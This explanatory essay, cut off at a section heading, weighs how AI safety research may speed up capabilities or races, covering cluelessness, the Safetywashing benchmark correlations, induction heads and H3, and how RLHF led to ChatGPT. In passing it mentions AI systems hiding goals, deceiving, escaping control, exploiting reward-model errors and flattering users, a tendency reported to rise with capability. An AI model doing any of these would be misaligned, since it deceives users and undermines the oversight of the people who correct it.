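# Setting aside capabilities spillover and race effects when valuing AI safety work

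## What does it mean to value AI safety work by its direct effect alone?

AI safety work is research, engineering and advocacy that aims to make a catastrophe from advanced AI less likely. Such catastrophes include AI systems escaping human control and small groups using AI to seize power. Foundations, governments and AI companies fund this work and have to compare projects that have little in common. A common shortcut is to value each project by its direct effect alone, which is how much risk it would remove if nothing else changed. Safety research can also make AI systems more capable, and advocacy can make companies or states compete harder, but evaluators often leave these effects out because they are hard to estimate. People who agree on nearly everything else about AI risk disagree about whether that is legitimate.

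A hypothetical funder has enough money for one of three projects. An interpretability grant would pay researchers to work out what happens inside a trained model, so that engineers could catch deception or hidden goals. A second project would help a talented engineer take a job at a safety-focused lab, a company that builds frontier AI and says reducing AI risk is one of its main purposes. A policy campaign would press a legislature to require safety testing. The funder scores each project by the risk it removes, with one point for each one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. The grant scores 10, the job 14 and the campaign 20 (these numbers are invented), so the funder chooses the campaign.

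### The terms the funder dropped

A fuller valuation of any of these projects has three terms:

*value = direct effect + capabilities spillover + race effect*

The direct effect is the change in risk that the project aims at, assuming that the pace of AI progress and the behaviour of competitors stay as they are. The funder scored only this effect. Capabilities spillover is progress in what AI systems can do, or in how well they sell, that results from safety work. For example, the interpretability team might find a flaw in how models learn, and a developer might use the finding to train a stronger model. The race effect is a change in how hard companies or states compete to build advanced AI. A good hire can help a safety-focused lab catch up with its rivals, which then work faster. A campaign that warns lawmakers about the power of AI can persuade some of them that their country should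 get it first.

Spillover and race effects both act partly through timelines, by bringing advanced AI forward or delaying it by days or weeks. An evaluator who added the timeline effect as a fourth term would therefore count the same weeks twice. Even if the arrival date stays the same, spillover can change which company leads, and a fiercer race can cause companies to skip tests.

Suppose the funder now asks two advisers to fill in the missing terms. One is an optimist about side effects, who thinks that the lab would spread good practice to its rivals and the campaign would calm the race. The other is a pessimist, who expects the opposite. Their totals are as invented as the funder's scores:

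| Project | Direct effect | Optimist's total | Pessimist's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability grant | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Post at a safety-focused lab | 14 | 20 | −2 |
| Policy campaign | 20 | 25 | −5 |

The optimist agrees with the funder's ranking, but the pessimist reverses it and would rather leave the money unspent than fund the post or the campaign.

In a 2020 talk to students, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of consequence that a simple cost-effectiveness analysis of a charity omits. Knock-on effects follow from the intended effect, as when extra years of school change a country's economy. Side effects arise by some other path, as when foreign-funded clinics weaken the pressure on a government to build its own. The same distinction applies to AI safety work. If a developer uses an interpretability result to build a stronger model, that is a knock-on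 effect of the understanding the funder paid for, and it tends to grow with the success of the research. If a researcher trains on a safety grant and then joins a capabilities team, that is a side effect, and it can happen even if the research fails. So a funder cannot avoid spillover just by picking better projects, since those may have more of it.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Nobody can trace all the consequences of an action, and for most actions this does not seem to matter. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves explains why, and in which cases this reassurance fails. Cluelessness is, roughly, being unable to say whether one option's expected consequences are better than, worse than, or as good as another's.

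Greaves's example of a harmless case, which she calls simple, is helping an old lady across the road. Doing so delays a few strangers by a few seconds, which changes which children some of them conceive, and one of those children may have a descendant who becomes a murderous dictator. But walking past could just as easily have produced the dictator. Every story about the distant effects of helping has an exact counterpart for not helping, and we have no reason to find either more plausible. The stories therefore get equal probability and cancel out in the expected value.

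In a complex case, there are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would tend to be substantially better than those of another, there are also reasons to think the reverse, and it is unclear how to weigh them. Greaves illustrates this with bednets against malaria. The standard calculation she describes counted the deaths of small children that the nets prevent. Preventing those deaths also changes the size of later populations, which could matter more than the deaths themselves. There are serious arguments that this change is good and serious arguments that it is bad. Because these arguments are of different kinds and are not symmetrical, an evaluator is not justified in assuming that they balance.

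Effects on AI progress look like the bednet case. The worry about the interpretability grant is that better insight into models helps developers improve them. The mirror image of this worry would be that *refusing* the grant helps developers improve their models, in the same way and with the same probability, and nobody has a reason to believe that. The actual opposing considerations are of a different sort: for example, the insight also lets developers find dangerous behaviour before release, or it helps the more careful companies keep up.

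Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview from July 2025, he considered what would happen if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies. He thought progress would slow a little, which he would like, all else equal, but that the withdrawal would still do more harm than good. He has a stake in that judgment, since he works at the AI company Anthropic, which his wife co-founded. Whether or not he is right, there is no agreed way to weigh the time gained against the loss of careful people from those companies.

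*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a discussion note, argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. If that is right, AI safety work is harder to evaluate, since even the effects that look symmetric would no longer cancel out.

The orthodox reply, which Lewis (2023) attributes to standard Bayesian thinking in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, is that the funder should put a precise number on every long-term ramification, add the numbers up and pick the option that is best in expectation. She can do this. If she gives the optimist and the pessimist a 50% chance each of being right, the grant scores 8, the post 9 and the campaign 10, so she keeps her original choice, the campaign. If she gives the optimist only a 40% chance, the grant wins with 7.8, against 7.0 for the campaign and 6.8 for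 the post. The grant overtakes the campaign when her confidence in the optimist falls below about 43%. It is hard to see what evidence about AI politics could justify 50% confidence over 40%.

Imprecise credences are a way of taking that difficulty seriously. On this approach a person's beliefs are a whole set of probability distributions, one for each weighting that the evidence leaves open, and the person declines to pick among them. The optimist's view and the pessimist's view both stay in the funder's set. Greaves considers three rules for acting on such a set, and they give the funder three different answers:

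- A liberal rule permits an option unless some single alternative beats it on every distribution. All three projects pass.
- A restrictive rule permits an option only if no alternative beats it on any distribution. No project passes.
- A third rule, which Greaves calls supervaluational, makes permissibility itself indeterminate where the distributions disagree. The grant and the campaign land in this limbo. The post is plainly ruled out, because something else beats it whichever adviser is right.

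She finds the third the most promising account of why such choices feel so uncomfortable, while allowing that the orthodox reply may be correct in the end. The liberal rule, known as the maximality rule, has awkward consequences of its own. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argues that if one combines it with how important and how inscrutable indirect effects are, many of the priority rankings that effective altruists have proposed come under strain. (Effective altruism is the movement, influential among AI safety funders, that tries to do as much good as possible with a given amount of money or time.)

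Greaves also has a doubt about the whole subject, because choosing a degree or deciding whether to have children meets the same three conditions, yet most people make these choices without feeling paralysed. Perhaps funders of AI safety should too. But a funder who claims to have found the best use of a million dollars is making a stronger claim than people usually make when they choose a degree.

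### Five reasons for leaving an effect out

Evaluators who report only the direct effect of AI safety work rarely say whether they set capabilities spillover and race effects aside or estimated them and found them negligible. The reasons they might give for these two choices depend on quite different assumptions.

**The effect is small.** Philosophers have made this claim about remote consequences in general. Greaves quotes J. J. C. Smart, who compared them to the furthest ripples on a pond, and replies that the ripples do not fade, because an act that changes who is born also changes everything those people do. For an AI project, the claim has to rest on an estimate of the side effects, and what that estimate should be compared with depends on the decision. If a funder is only deciding whether to support the interpretability grant, side effects of −1 to −3 don't change the answer, because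 the direct effect is 10. If a rival grant scores 9 and has no side effects, the same side effects can put the rival ahead. A ranking can safely omit side effects if they differ between projects by less than the direct effects do. Even an enormous spillover would not change the ranking if every project shared it equally, though it might still mean that the funder should support none of them.

**The effect cancels out.** This could mean that a project's many actual consequences add up to roughly zero, which Greaves shows is unlikely. If each consequence is worth plus or minus one unit at random, the sum's average distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of consequences, and is about 80 units for 10,000 of them. More plausibly, it means that the effects cancel in expectation, as in the stories about the old lady. That requires symmetry, which is missing wherever there is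 a specific mechanism for spillover, and listing one argument for speed and one against it does not establish symmetry.

**It would have happened anyway.** If another team was about to make the same discovery, the grant did not accelerate capabilities, or did so by only a few weeks. This argument from replaceability depends on who else was close and how close they were. An evaluator who assumes that others would have produced the capabilities advance must also consider whether others would have produced the safety advance, which may reduce the direct effect too.

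**Nobody knows whether the effect is good or bad, so it should not count.** In her talk, Greaves discusses a similar policy of ignoring whatever we cannot even estimate, and compares it to searching under the lamppost because that is where the light is. She finds the policy tempting but thinks it is wrong. An effect of unknown sign has zero expected value only if the good and bad possibilities balance exactly, and then the reason to leave it out is that they cancel, not that the sign is unknown. Otherwise, the evaluator needs a decision rule that allows leaving out effects of unknown sign even though their expected value is not zero. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues propose such a rule in *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025).

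**A simple rule works better in practice.** On this view, the omitted terms matter, but trying to estimate them doesn't lead to better choices. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, defend a similar position for ordinary decisions by distinguishing choosing well (substantive rationality) from deciding in a sensible way (procedural rationality). For AI safety, the rule "count the direct effect and stop" would need some record of doing better than the alternatives in similar situations. That record is hard to get because someone who speeds up AI by a month may never learn what effect this had, whereas someone with a bad rule for choosing restaurants finds out within a week. *Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?* also argues that even if everyday rules of thumb cope well with local surprises, they may not cope with surprises on the scale of humanity's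 long-term future.

Some of these reasons conflict. Calling an effect small implies that somebody has some idea of its size, which people who call its sign unknowable usually deny. An evaluator who switches between the two reasons when challenged has not made a case for either.

### The odds that safety work helps

People in the field take seriously the possibility that their work does harm. In the same July 2025 interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, asked Karnofsky whether someone on a well-defined AI safety project could be reasonably confident of helping, at odds of 60 to 40, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. Karnofsky said there was somewhat more clarity than ten years earlier, but not much. He thinks anyone who aims to improve the long-run future and feels confident of succeeding is mistaken.

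He then took alignment research, which seems about as benign as AI work gets, and listed ways it could backfire. A promising method might draw people away from another that would have worked. It might succeed well enough to create a false sense of security. Better control over AI could help a malicious group take power. Alignment results also shape policy by changing how tractable the problem looks, and almost any policy either centralises power over AI, which makes tyranny easier, or disperses it, which makes AI harder to regulate.

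AI safety work could also do harm in other ways. A loud campaign can turn a political party against the cause it promotes. Techniques for controlling AI systems could set those systems against the people who control them, and if the systems turn out to have interests that matter morally, controlling them may itself be wrong. Several of these harms are neither spillover nor race effects, so a funder who estimates all three terms of the valuation will have a better estimate than before, but still an incomplete one. Greaves makes the same criticism of GiveWell's bednet analysis, which by 2020 included many effects missing from the 2012 version but still almost nothing on later generations.

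Wiblin granted that 51 to 49 sounds realistic over a billion years. But he thought 60 to 40 was fair over 20, 30 or 50 years for alignment, security and research into how models work, though he added that any given piece of work will most likely make no difference. Karnofsky partly agreed, saying that 60 to 40 becomes more reasonable as the scope narrows. But he said most people enter AI safety because of the larger scope, where he put the odds at "worse than 51/49". He meant slightly better than even, since he still called AI safety a great cause and said he was excited to work in it.

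These are two people's personal estimates, given in conversation and not based on a model, and they concern only the sign of the effect. A project's value also depends on the size of the possible gain and loss. If the two are equally large, 60 to 40 odds give an expected value of a fifth of that size, and 51 to 49 odds give a fiftieth. If the possible loss is even 5% larger than the possible gain, the expected value at 51 to 49 is negative. A funder whose direct scores assume that the sign is settled has therefore skipped the part of the question on which Karnofsky and Wiblin differ.

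Wiblin also objected that if the whole field doubled in size, with twice as many people in every kind of technical and governance work, the chance that this helps would surely be better than 51%. Karnofsky agreed, because noise falls as the sample grows. This holds if the projects are independent. With 10,000 independent projects of equal size, each with a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of harming, the total is positive about 98% of the time. But spillover and race effects are the least likely of all to be independent. If safety work in general makes AI more useful and so makes it arrive sooner, and if its arriving sooner is bad, then the error has the same sign in thousands of projects at once, and doubling the field doubles the error.

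## How does safety research speed up AI capabilities, and can the spillover be measured?

Doubling the field doubles the error only if safety work makes AI more capable. That requires a training method, a finding, a test or a person to move from safety research to the teams that build stronger models. There are examples of all four, but the evidence that they sped up capabilities progress is much better for some than for others.

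### From a safety result to a stronger model

Some methods for controlling a model also make it more useful. The most disputed example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. A less famous example comes from scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. Grading every step of a model's reasoning, rather than only its final answer, lets a supervisor see where the model went wrong. But it also trains the model to do better at mathematics. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) complain that researchers increasingly use the term "scalable oversight" for this kind of feedback and for work that raises maths scores.

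Findings about how models work can also help people who design new ones. The best-documented case concerns the Transformer, the design behind most large language models. A Transformer relies on attention, an operation that compares every piece of a text with every other piece, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. State space models need less computation because they read a text in order and keep a running summary of fixed size, but in 2022 they were still clearly worse than Transformers at language.

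Interpretability research helped to explain why. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a Transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it then. They argued that this ability accounts for most of what a Transformer can learn from examples in its prompt. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used the idea to test state space models. In their induction-head task, a model reads a string of symbols containing a special marker. When the marker comes up again at the end, the model has to recall the symbol that followed it the first time. In a related task, associative recall, it has to supply the value that belongs to a given key. Small two-layer models scored as follows, in percent:

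| Design | Score on the induction-head task | Score on associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| H3 (new state space design) | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| S4D (older state space design) | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces (older state space design) | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs could not remember what came after a particular event or compare distant parts of a text. They built H3 to do both. The gain carried over to ordinary English, which they tested by measuring perplexity. Lower perplexity means a model predicts the next word better. The older designs scored 24.9 and 24.0, H3 scored 21.0, and a Transformer scored 20.6. A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers beat the Transformer with 19.6.

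In the follow-up, *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) credit interpretability research even more openly. They chose their design with the help of tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". At 335 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), Hyena matched a Transformer's perplexity with 20% less training computation.

Later work has weakened an objection that some safety researchers raised to these papers in 2023. They said that other architectures had claimed inspiration from interpretability before, and that none had improved a state-of-the-art model or kept its advantage as models grew. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) simplified the H3 architecture and again used induction heads as one of two tasks to motivate its changes. In 2025 the chipmaker NVIDIA released models that consist mostly of Mamba-2 layers and mixture-of-experts layers (which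 use only part of the network for each word), with a few attention layers (*NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, 2025). *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that one of these models has up to 3.3 times the throughput of competing models at equal or better accuracy. NVIDIA was still using the hybrid design for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

So a safety-motivated finding did contribute to models that companies release, but it is unclear how much of the 3.3 figure is due to that finding. The figure covers the whole design, including the mixture of experts, and it measures how fast the model runs, not how clever it is. State space models were also being developed before anyone described induction heads, and Fu and colleagues credit associative recall to separate work. Interpretability gave the designers a good test for diagnosing a weakness that they might have found without it, though perhaps later.

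Evaluations can become targets for developers. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a search engine. Its creators hoped it would support experiments in scalable oversight, where people try to get truthful answers from a system that knows more than they do. Developers now quote GPQA scores as evidence of scientific ability when they launch models, which gives them a commercial reason to train for it. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, remark that developers sometimes train AI systems to the benchmark, much as a school may teach to the SAT. That alone does not show that GPQA made any model more capable, since teaching to a test can raise the score and little else. Evaluations that a computer can grade carry more risk, because developers can use the grade directly as a training reward.

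Spillover also happens when people change jobs. In 2025 former staff of Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, founded Mechanize, a company that builds simulated work tasks for training AI agents and aims to automate the whole economy. People worried about AI risk have relied on Epoch's work and helped to pay for it, though Epoch is not a safety organisation in the narrow sense. A funder who helps someone become an expert on AI progress cannot control what that person does next. Benchmarks would not capture this kind of spillover, and its size depends on what the founders would otherwise have done, since talented machine learning researchers have other ways into the industry.

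### Improving safety relative to capabilities

If the two kinds of progress are so entangled, researchers need a way to tell whether a project favours safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, propose that safety research should improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning and sequential decision-making. They call gains in general capabilities that come as a by-product of safety work "capabilities externalities". They say these gains have mixed effects on safety because a more intelligent model avoids some accidents but can do more damage if someone misuses it or it escapes control.

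Their example is anomaly detection, in which a system flags inputs unlike anything it met in training. Image classifiers tend to get better at this as they get more accurate, even if nobody works on it. A researcher therefore deserves credit only for improvement beyond what the extra accuracy would have brought. One can write this as

*relative improvement = gain in safety score − b × gain in capability score*

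where *b* is the number of safety points that normally come with each capability point. Suppose *b* is 0.5. A method that raises detection by 3 points and accuracy by 4 has a relative improvement of 1, while a method that raises detection by 2 points and leaves accuracy alone has a relative improvement of 2. The second method looks worse on the safety benchmark but does more for the balance. (The formula is a simple way of making their test concrete, and the numbers are invented.)

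Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure how much a method improves its safety metric and how it affects a standard measure of general ability, such as accuracy on the ImageNet image dataset. More cautious researchers can aim for no effect on capabilities. The advice also helps researchers choose goals. Truthfulness, for example, combines accuracy, calibration (being as confident as one's record justifies) and honesty. Accuracy is plainly a capability, so researchers who want a clear gain in safety should work on calibration and honesty.

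Some researchers object that certain safety problems only appear in highly capable models, so safety researchers have to build such models first. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of neglected problems can be studied now, and that the rest of the field will build the capable models anyway, since capabilities research is hardly neglected.

A different objection is that the balance is the wrong thing to maximise. One project might yield 1 unit of safety and no capabilities, while another yields 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities. A strict rule against spillover and a comparison of ratios both favour the smaller project, but total risk is what matters. If each unit of capabilities does as much harm as *X* units of safety do good, the larger project is worth 10 − *X* units of safety, which is more than the smaller project's 1 whenever *X* is below 9. The rule therefore can't replace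 an estimate of *X*, which depends on how much risk a faster timeline adds. The objection seems right to me, but measuring spillover is still useful, because valuing a project requires both *X* and the amount of spillover.

People also disagree about what counts as a capability. Models that confidently state falsehoods are hard to sell, so honesty research makes AI products more valuable, as does nearly any work that makes models more reliable. Defenders of the test reply that commercial value is different from general ability. They grant that safer products may attract investment, but think this speeds up AI much less than working on capabilities directly. They add that a researcher who refused to cause any acceleration could not talk publicly about AI risk, because that also draws attention to AI. A funder who wants to measure the whole spillover still has to count the effect on sales,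 which accuracy benchmarks don't measure.

The test also misses how work on induction heads led to H3. That work described existing Transformers and did not make them more accurate, so a standard benchmark would have shown no effect in 2022. The effect came later, when other people used the finding to build H3.

### What *Safetywashing* measured

Two years later, Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, examined whether common safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. They collected the scores of 26 language models tuned for chat on 12 capability benchmarks, covering areas such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark to the same mean and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that differed most between models. This combination captured 70.8% of the variation between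 the models, and they used each model's value on this combination as its capabilities score.

They next ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking agreed with the capabilities ranking (the Spearman correlation). A correlation of 100% means the more capable model is always the safer one according to the benchmark, and −100% means it is always the less safe one. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treat anything under 40% as low.

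| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with the capabilities score |
|---|---|
| Human preference for a model's answers | 62.1% (Chatbot Arena), 78.7% (MT-Bench) |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82.2% (ETHICS) |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% (TruthfulQA) |
| Questions used in scalable oversight | 77.7% (GPQA), 88.8% (QuALITY) |
| Robustness to misleading or altered text | 45.8% to 81.5% |
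| Social bias | −37.3% to 33.2% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round safeguards) | −42.8% to −28.4% |
| Ethical behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% (MACHIAVELLI) |
| Not flattering the user | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −87.5% to −81.1% |

Around half of the benchmarks turned out to be closely tied to general ability. A company could train a larger model, watch these scores rise and advertise the result as progress on safety, which is what Ren and colleagues mean by safetywashing. They see similar incentives for researchers who apply for grants. The negative correlations matter at least as much for a funder. More capable chat models flattered their users more, so nobody should expect scale alone to fix that. (The weapons result is less surprising, because the benchmark counts knowledge of dangerous subjects against a model.)

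Calibration shows how much can depend on the choice of metric. The Brier score, a common measure of the quality of probability forecasts, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models. Another measure, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The reason is in the algebra:

*Brier score = squared calibration error + refinement*

The refinement term of the Brier score is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of answers that are correct at a given level of confidence. It shrinks towards zero as a model approaches perfect accuracy, even if its calibration hasn't improved. A research team that used the Brier score to compare the calibration of different models would therefore mostly be measuring accuracy.

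Ren and colleagues conclude that verbal arguments are a poor guide to which research areas are distinct from capabilities. They list plausible arguments on both sides for most areas, and the correlations often support neither side. For example, resistance to altered text and resistance to jailbreaks are both forms of adversarial robustness, but only the first tends to increase with general ability.

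These correlations are imprecise. With 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 40% would be compatible with a true value from about 0% to nearly 70%, and these models are not fully independent because many come from the same families. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and the strongest are Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B. Correlations can change as models improve. Ren and colleagues suspect that some older robustness benchmarks did measure something separate from general capabilities in earlier models, and they recommend regular reassessment as training methods change.

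### Why a correlation does not show a speed-up

The table's correlations compare finished models, most of which differ in size and in the amount of computation used to build them. A high correlation therefore suggests that whatever makes models more capable also raises the safety score. Comparing finished models cannot show the reverse effect, spillover from safety research to capabilities, so the table does not identify which safety research accelerates AI.

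TruthfulQA has a correlation of 81.2%, but a researcher might raise a model's score with a filter that blocks common myths, which would not improve its general ability. The correlation across models would stay high, but the project would have no spillover. Jailbreak resistance has a negative correlation, yet a company that achieves it may feel able to release a more powerful product sooner. Interpretability is not in the table because Ren and colleagues left out transparency research, which had no well-established benchmarks. Their method therefore does not measure spillover from the kind of work that led to H3.

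A high correlation is relevant to the direct effect. If a safety problem will shrink anyway as models improve, research on it removes less risk than it seems to. This is a reason to lower the first term in the three-term valuation. Treating the same correlation as evidence of a large second term would be double counting.

Measuring spillover properly would take something closer to the history of H3: a finding, a later design whose authors say they used it, an experiment showing how much the design gains, and an estimate of when others would have reached the same result. This is slow, and it only covers cases in which the people who benefited say so, which excludes companies that keep their training methods secret.

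### An estimate for the whole field

Another approach is to ask how much all safety research together could speed up capabilities. In an online discussion soon after ChatGPT launched, a researcher who had done early work on human feedback estimated that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about spillover, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He thought adding 10% more people to capabilities research would speed up progress by perhaps 3%. Both figures are one person's guesses, based on what he called a rough argument from first principles.

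The 3% reflects crowding and computing power. Extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work, and they share a limited supply of chips on which to test ideas. The step from 3% to 1% adds a further assumption, that the average safety researcher contributes less than a third as much to capabilities as the average capabilities researcher. Both assumptions can be varied. The table gives the speed-up from a safety workforce equal to a tenth of the capabilities workforce, if progress grows as a fixed power of the effective number of researchers:

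| A safety researcher's contribution to capabilities, compared with a capabilities researcher's | If 10% more capabilities researchers add 3% | If they add 6% | If they add 10% (no crowding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| One third | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| The same | 3.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |

If safety researchers contribute only a tenth as much to capabilities as capabilities researchers do, the speed-up stays under 1% even on quite pessimistic assumptions about crowding. If they contribute half as much, it does not. Over ten years, a 1% speed-up brings the end point forward by about 36 days, and a 3.3% speed-up by nearly four months. Whether 36 days is a lot depends on how valuable that time would have been.

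Averages may be the wrong measure here, though. Critics of the estimate argued that safety researchers produce more than their share of the field's important ideas because they think unusually hard about what advanced AI would look like. If a few ideas account for most of the progress, what the typical safety researcher does is almost irrelevant.

A single idea as good as Hyena could speed up capabilities as much as ten years of safety research would at the estimated 1%. Hyena's 20% saving means that the same computing power goes 25% further. If effective computing power, which combines better hardware, more spending and better methods, grows tenfold a year, the field gains 25% about every five weeks. An idea that good would therefore save about five weeks, provided it worked in the largest models and nobody else was about to find it. Ten years at 1% also comes to about five weeks. If effective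 computing power only doubled each year, the idea would save nearly four months. Poli and colleagues measured their saving on a model that is tiny by the standards of leading systems, so Hyena itself probably did not have this effect.

The estimate's author answered that AI researchers consistently overrate clever ideas and underrate spending money on larger models. In his view, people concerned about safety did accelerate AI, but mainly when some of them at OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model much larger than its predecessors. They expected it to be a big advance in capabilities, so the acceleration was not a by-product of safety research. If he is right, a funder should worry less about what an interpretability team might discover and more about whether a grantee intends to build stronger models. Mamba is some evidence against his view, because that change of architecture later ended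 up in widely available models. It does not refute him, because those models also depend on scale.

### When AI systems do the safety research

The estimate counts people, but AI systems now do part of the research. OpenAI's 2022 alignment plan was to train AI systems that could do alignment research better than humans, and to use them to align more capable successors. Critics immediately objected that such systems could also help with capabilities research, and that competition would push companies to use them for it. Supporters hoped that the two kinds of research differ enough for an AI assistant to help safety more. They argued that alignment research still needs basic concepts and a clear statement of its problems, whereas capabilities research can progress by running many experiments.

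Hong and colleagues recently gave AI systems tasks that Epoch AI staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The best systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. These were not alignment tasks, but a system that can plan research projects for an alignment team can probably do the same for a team that wants to train models more cheaply.

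Suppose a company gives its safety team a tenth of the computing time available for research agents, and the safety team finds a way to make the agents twice as productive. If the other teams adopt the improvement, they do nine tenths of the extra research. The safety team then has more results but less time to use them, because capabilities are advancing faster. By the test Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed, the balance between safety and capabilities has not improved, because both kinds of research have doubled.

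The outcome is different if the improvement is useful only for safety, such as a better way to check whether a model is hiding its goals, or if the company gives the safety team a larger share of computing time as the agents improve. An outside funder can ask about that share before paying for the tools, and the share is easier to measure than the influence of a published idea.

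## Did research on human feedback speed up the chatbot boom?

RLHF, or training on human feedback, began as safety research, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which it released on 30 November 2022. Many people who worry about AI risk regard this as the clearest case of capabilities spillover, because ChatGPT drew a rush of money and competitors into the industry. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early research, answers that a chatbot trained in a simpler way would have had much the same effect. Guesses at the time lost range from a few days to sixteen weeks, though they are not all guesses at the same quantity.

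### How human feedback trains a model

Developers first train a language model to predict how a text continues, and this alone does not make it good at following instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give the example of a request, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with more story ideas of the same sort. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with human feedback, wrote the story. (They picked the prompt because it shows the difference well.) The training had three steps:

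1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate these demonstrations. This is called supervised tuning, and OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for it.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences. It takes in a prompt and an answer and produces a single number.
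3. The model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, this time with no human rating them. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the model so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

Long Ouyang, in a podcast by the software company Arize, compared the reward model to the score in a video game. A formula for the chance that a contractor prefers answer A to answer B gives the scores their meaning:

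*P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))*

Here *r* is the reward. If the two answers have equal rewards, the chance that a contractor prefers A is 50%. If A is one point ahead, the chance is 73%, and if A is two points ahead, 88%. Training the reward model means finding scores that make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible. Ranking nine answers to one prompt yields 36 such choices.

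Reinforcement learning can exploit errors in the reward model, which is only reliable for answers similar to those it learned from. OpenAI therefore subtracts a penalty:

*adjusted reward = r − β × log(new probability of the answer / old probability)*

The old probability is the one the model gave the answer after supervised tuning. If reinforcement learning makes an answer ten times as likely, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 2.3, so with a β of 0.1 (an invented value) the answer loses 0.23 points of reward. The model therefore moves away from its old behaviour only as far as the gain in reward outweighs this penalty.

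### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people watch pairs of clips from Atari games and robot simulations, each a second or two long, and choose the better one. About an hour of this was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify with a formula. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, so the method looked practical for modern AI. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to reduce the risk that AI systems pursue objectives their designers did not intend. They built on earlier work on learning from human ratings, citing examples from as early as 2009, and made it work with deep neural networks on much harder tasks.

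Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). With 5,000 comparisons they taught it to continue stories in a requested style, and people preferred its continuations to the untuned model's 86% of the time. Summarising was harder, and after 60,000 comparisons the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Raters liked these summaries better than ones written by people, but no better than the article's first three sentences. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI returned to the task with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. Christiano later wrote that this work had developed the method until it seemed ready for products.

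InstructGPT extended reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for. OpenAI's contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They chose a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model over GPT-3 85% of the time. Reinforcement learning for that larger model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, money spent on aligning existing models went further than money spent on training larger ones. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a short comment from the same period, recommended the method even to people who cared only about capabilities. The method's commercial value was therefore publicly known in the months before ChatGPT.

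A model that customers prefer is not necessarily more capable in general. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI recovered much, but not all, of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training. Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a test that compares a method's safety gains with its effect on general ability, and it would have shown little or no spillover from RLHF in this case. If RLHF sped up AI in 2022, it did so mainly by making models easier to use and sell.

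ChatGPT was trained in almost the same way. OpenAI (2022) started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished its initial training early that year. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both user and assistant, and ranked alternative replies for the reward model. ChatGPT was free during what OpenAI called a research preview. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) cites estimates that ChatGPT had 100 million users by January 2023, and reports that Microsoft was building the technology into its Bing search engine under a $10 billion deal.

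### Christiano's defence

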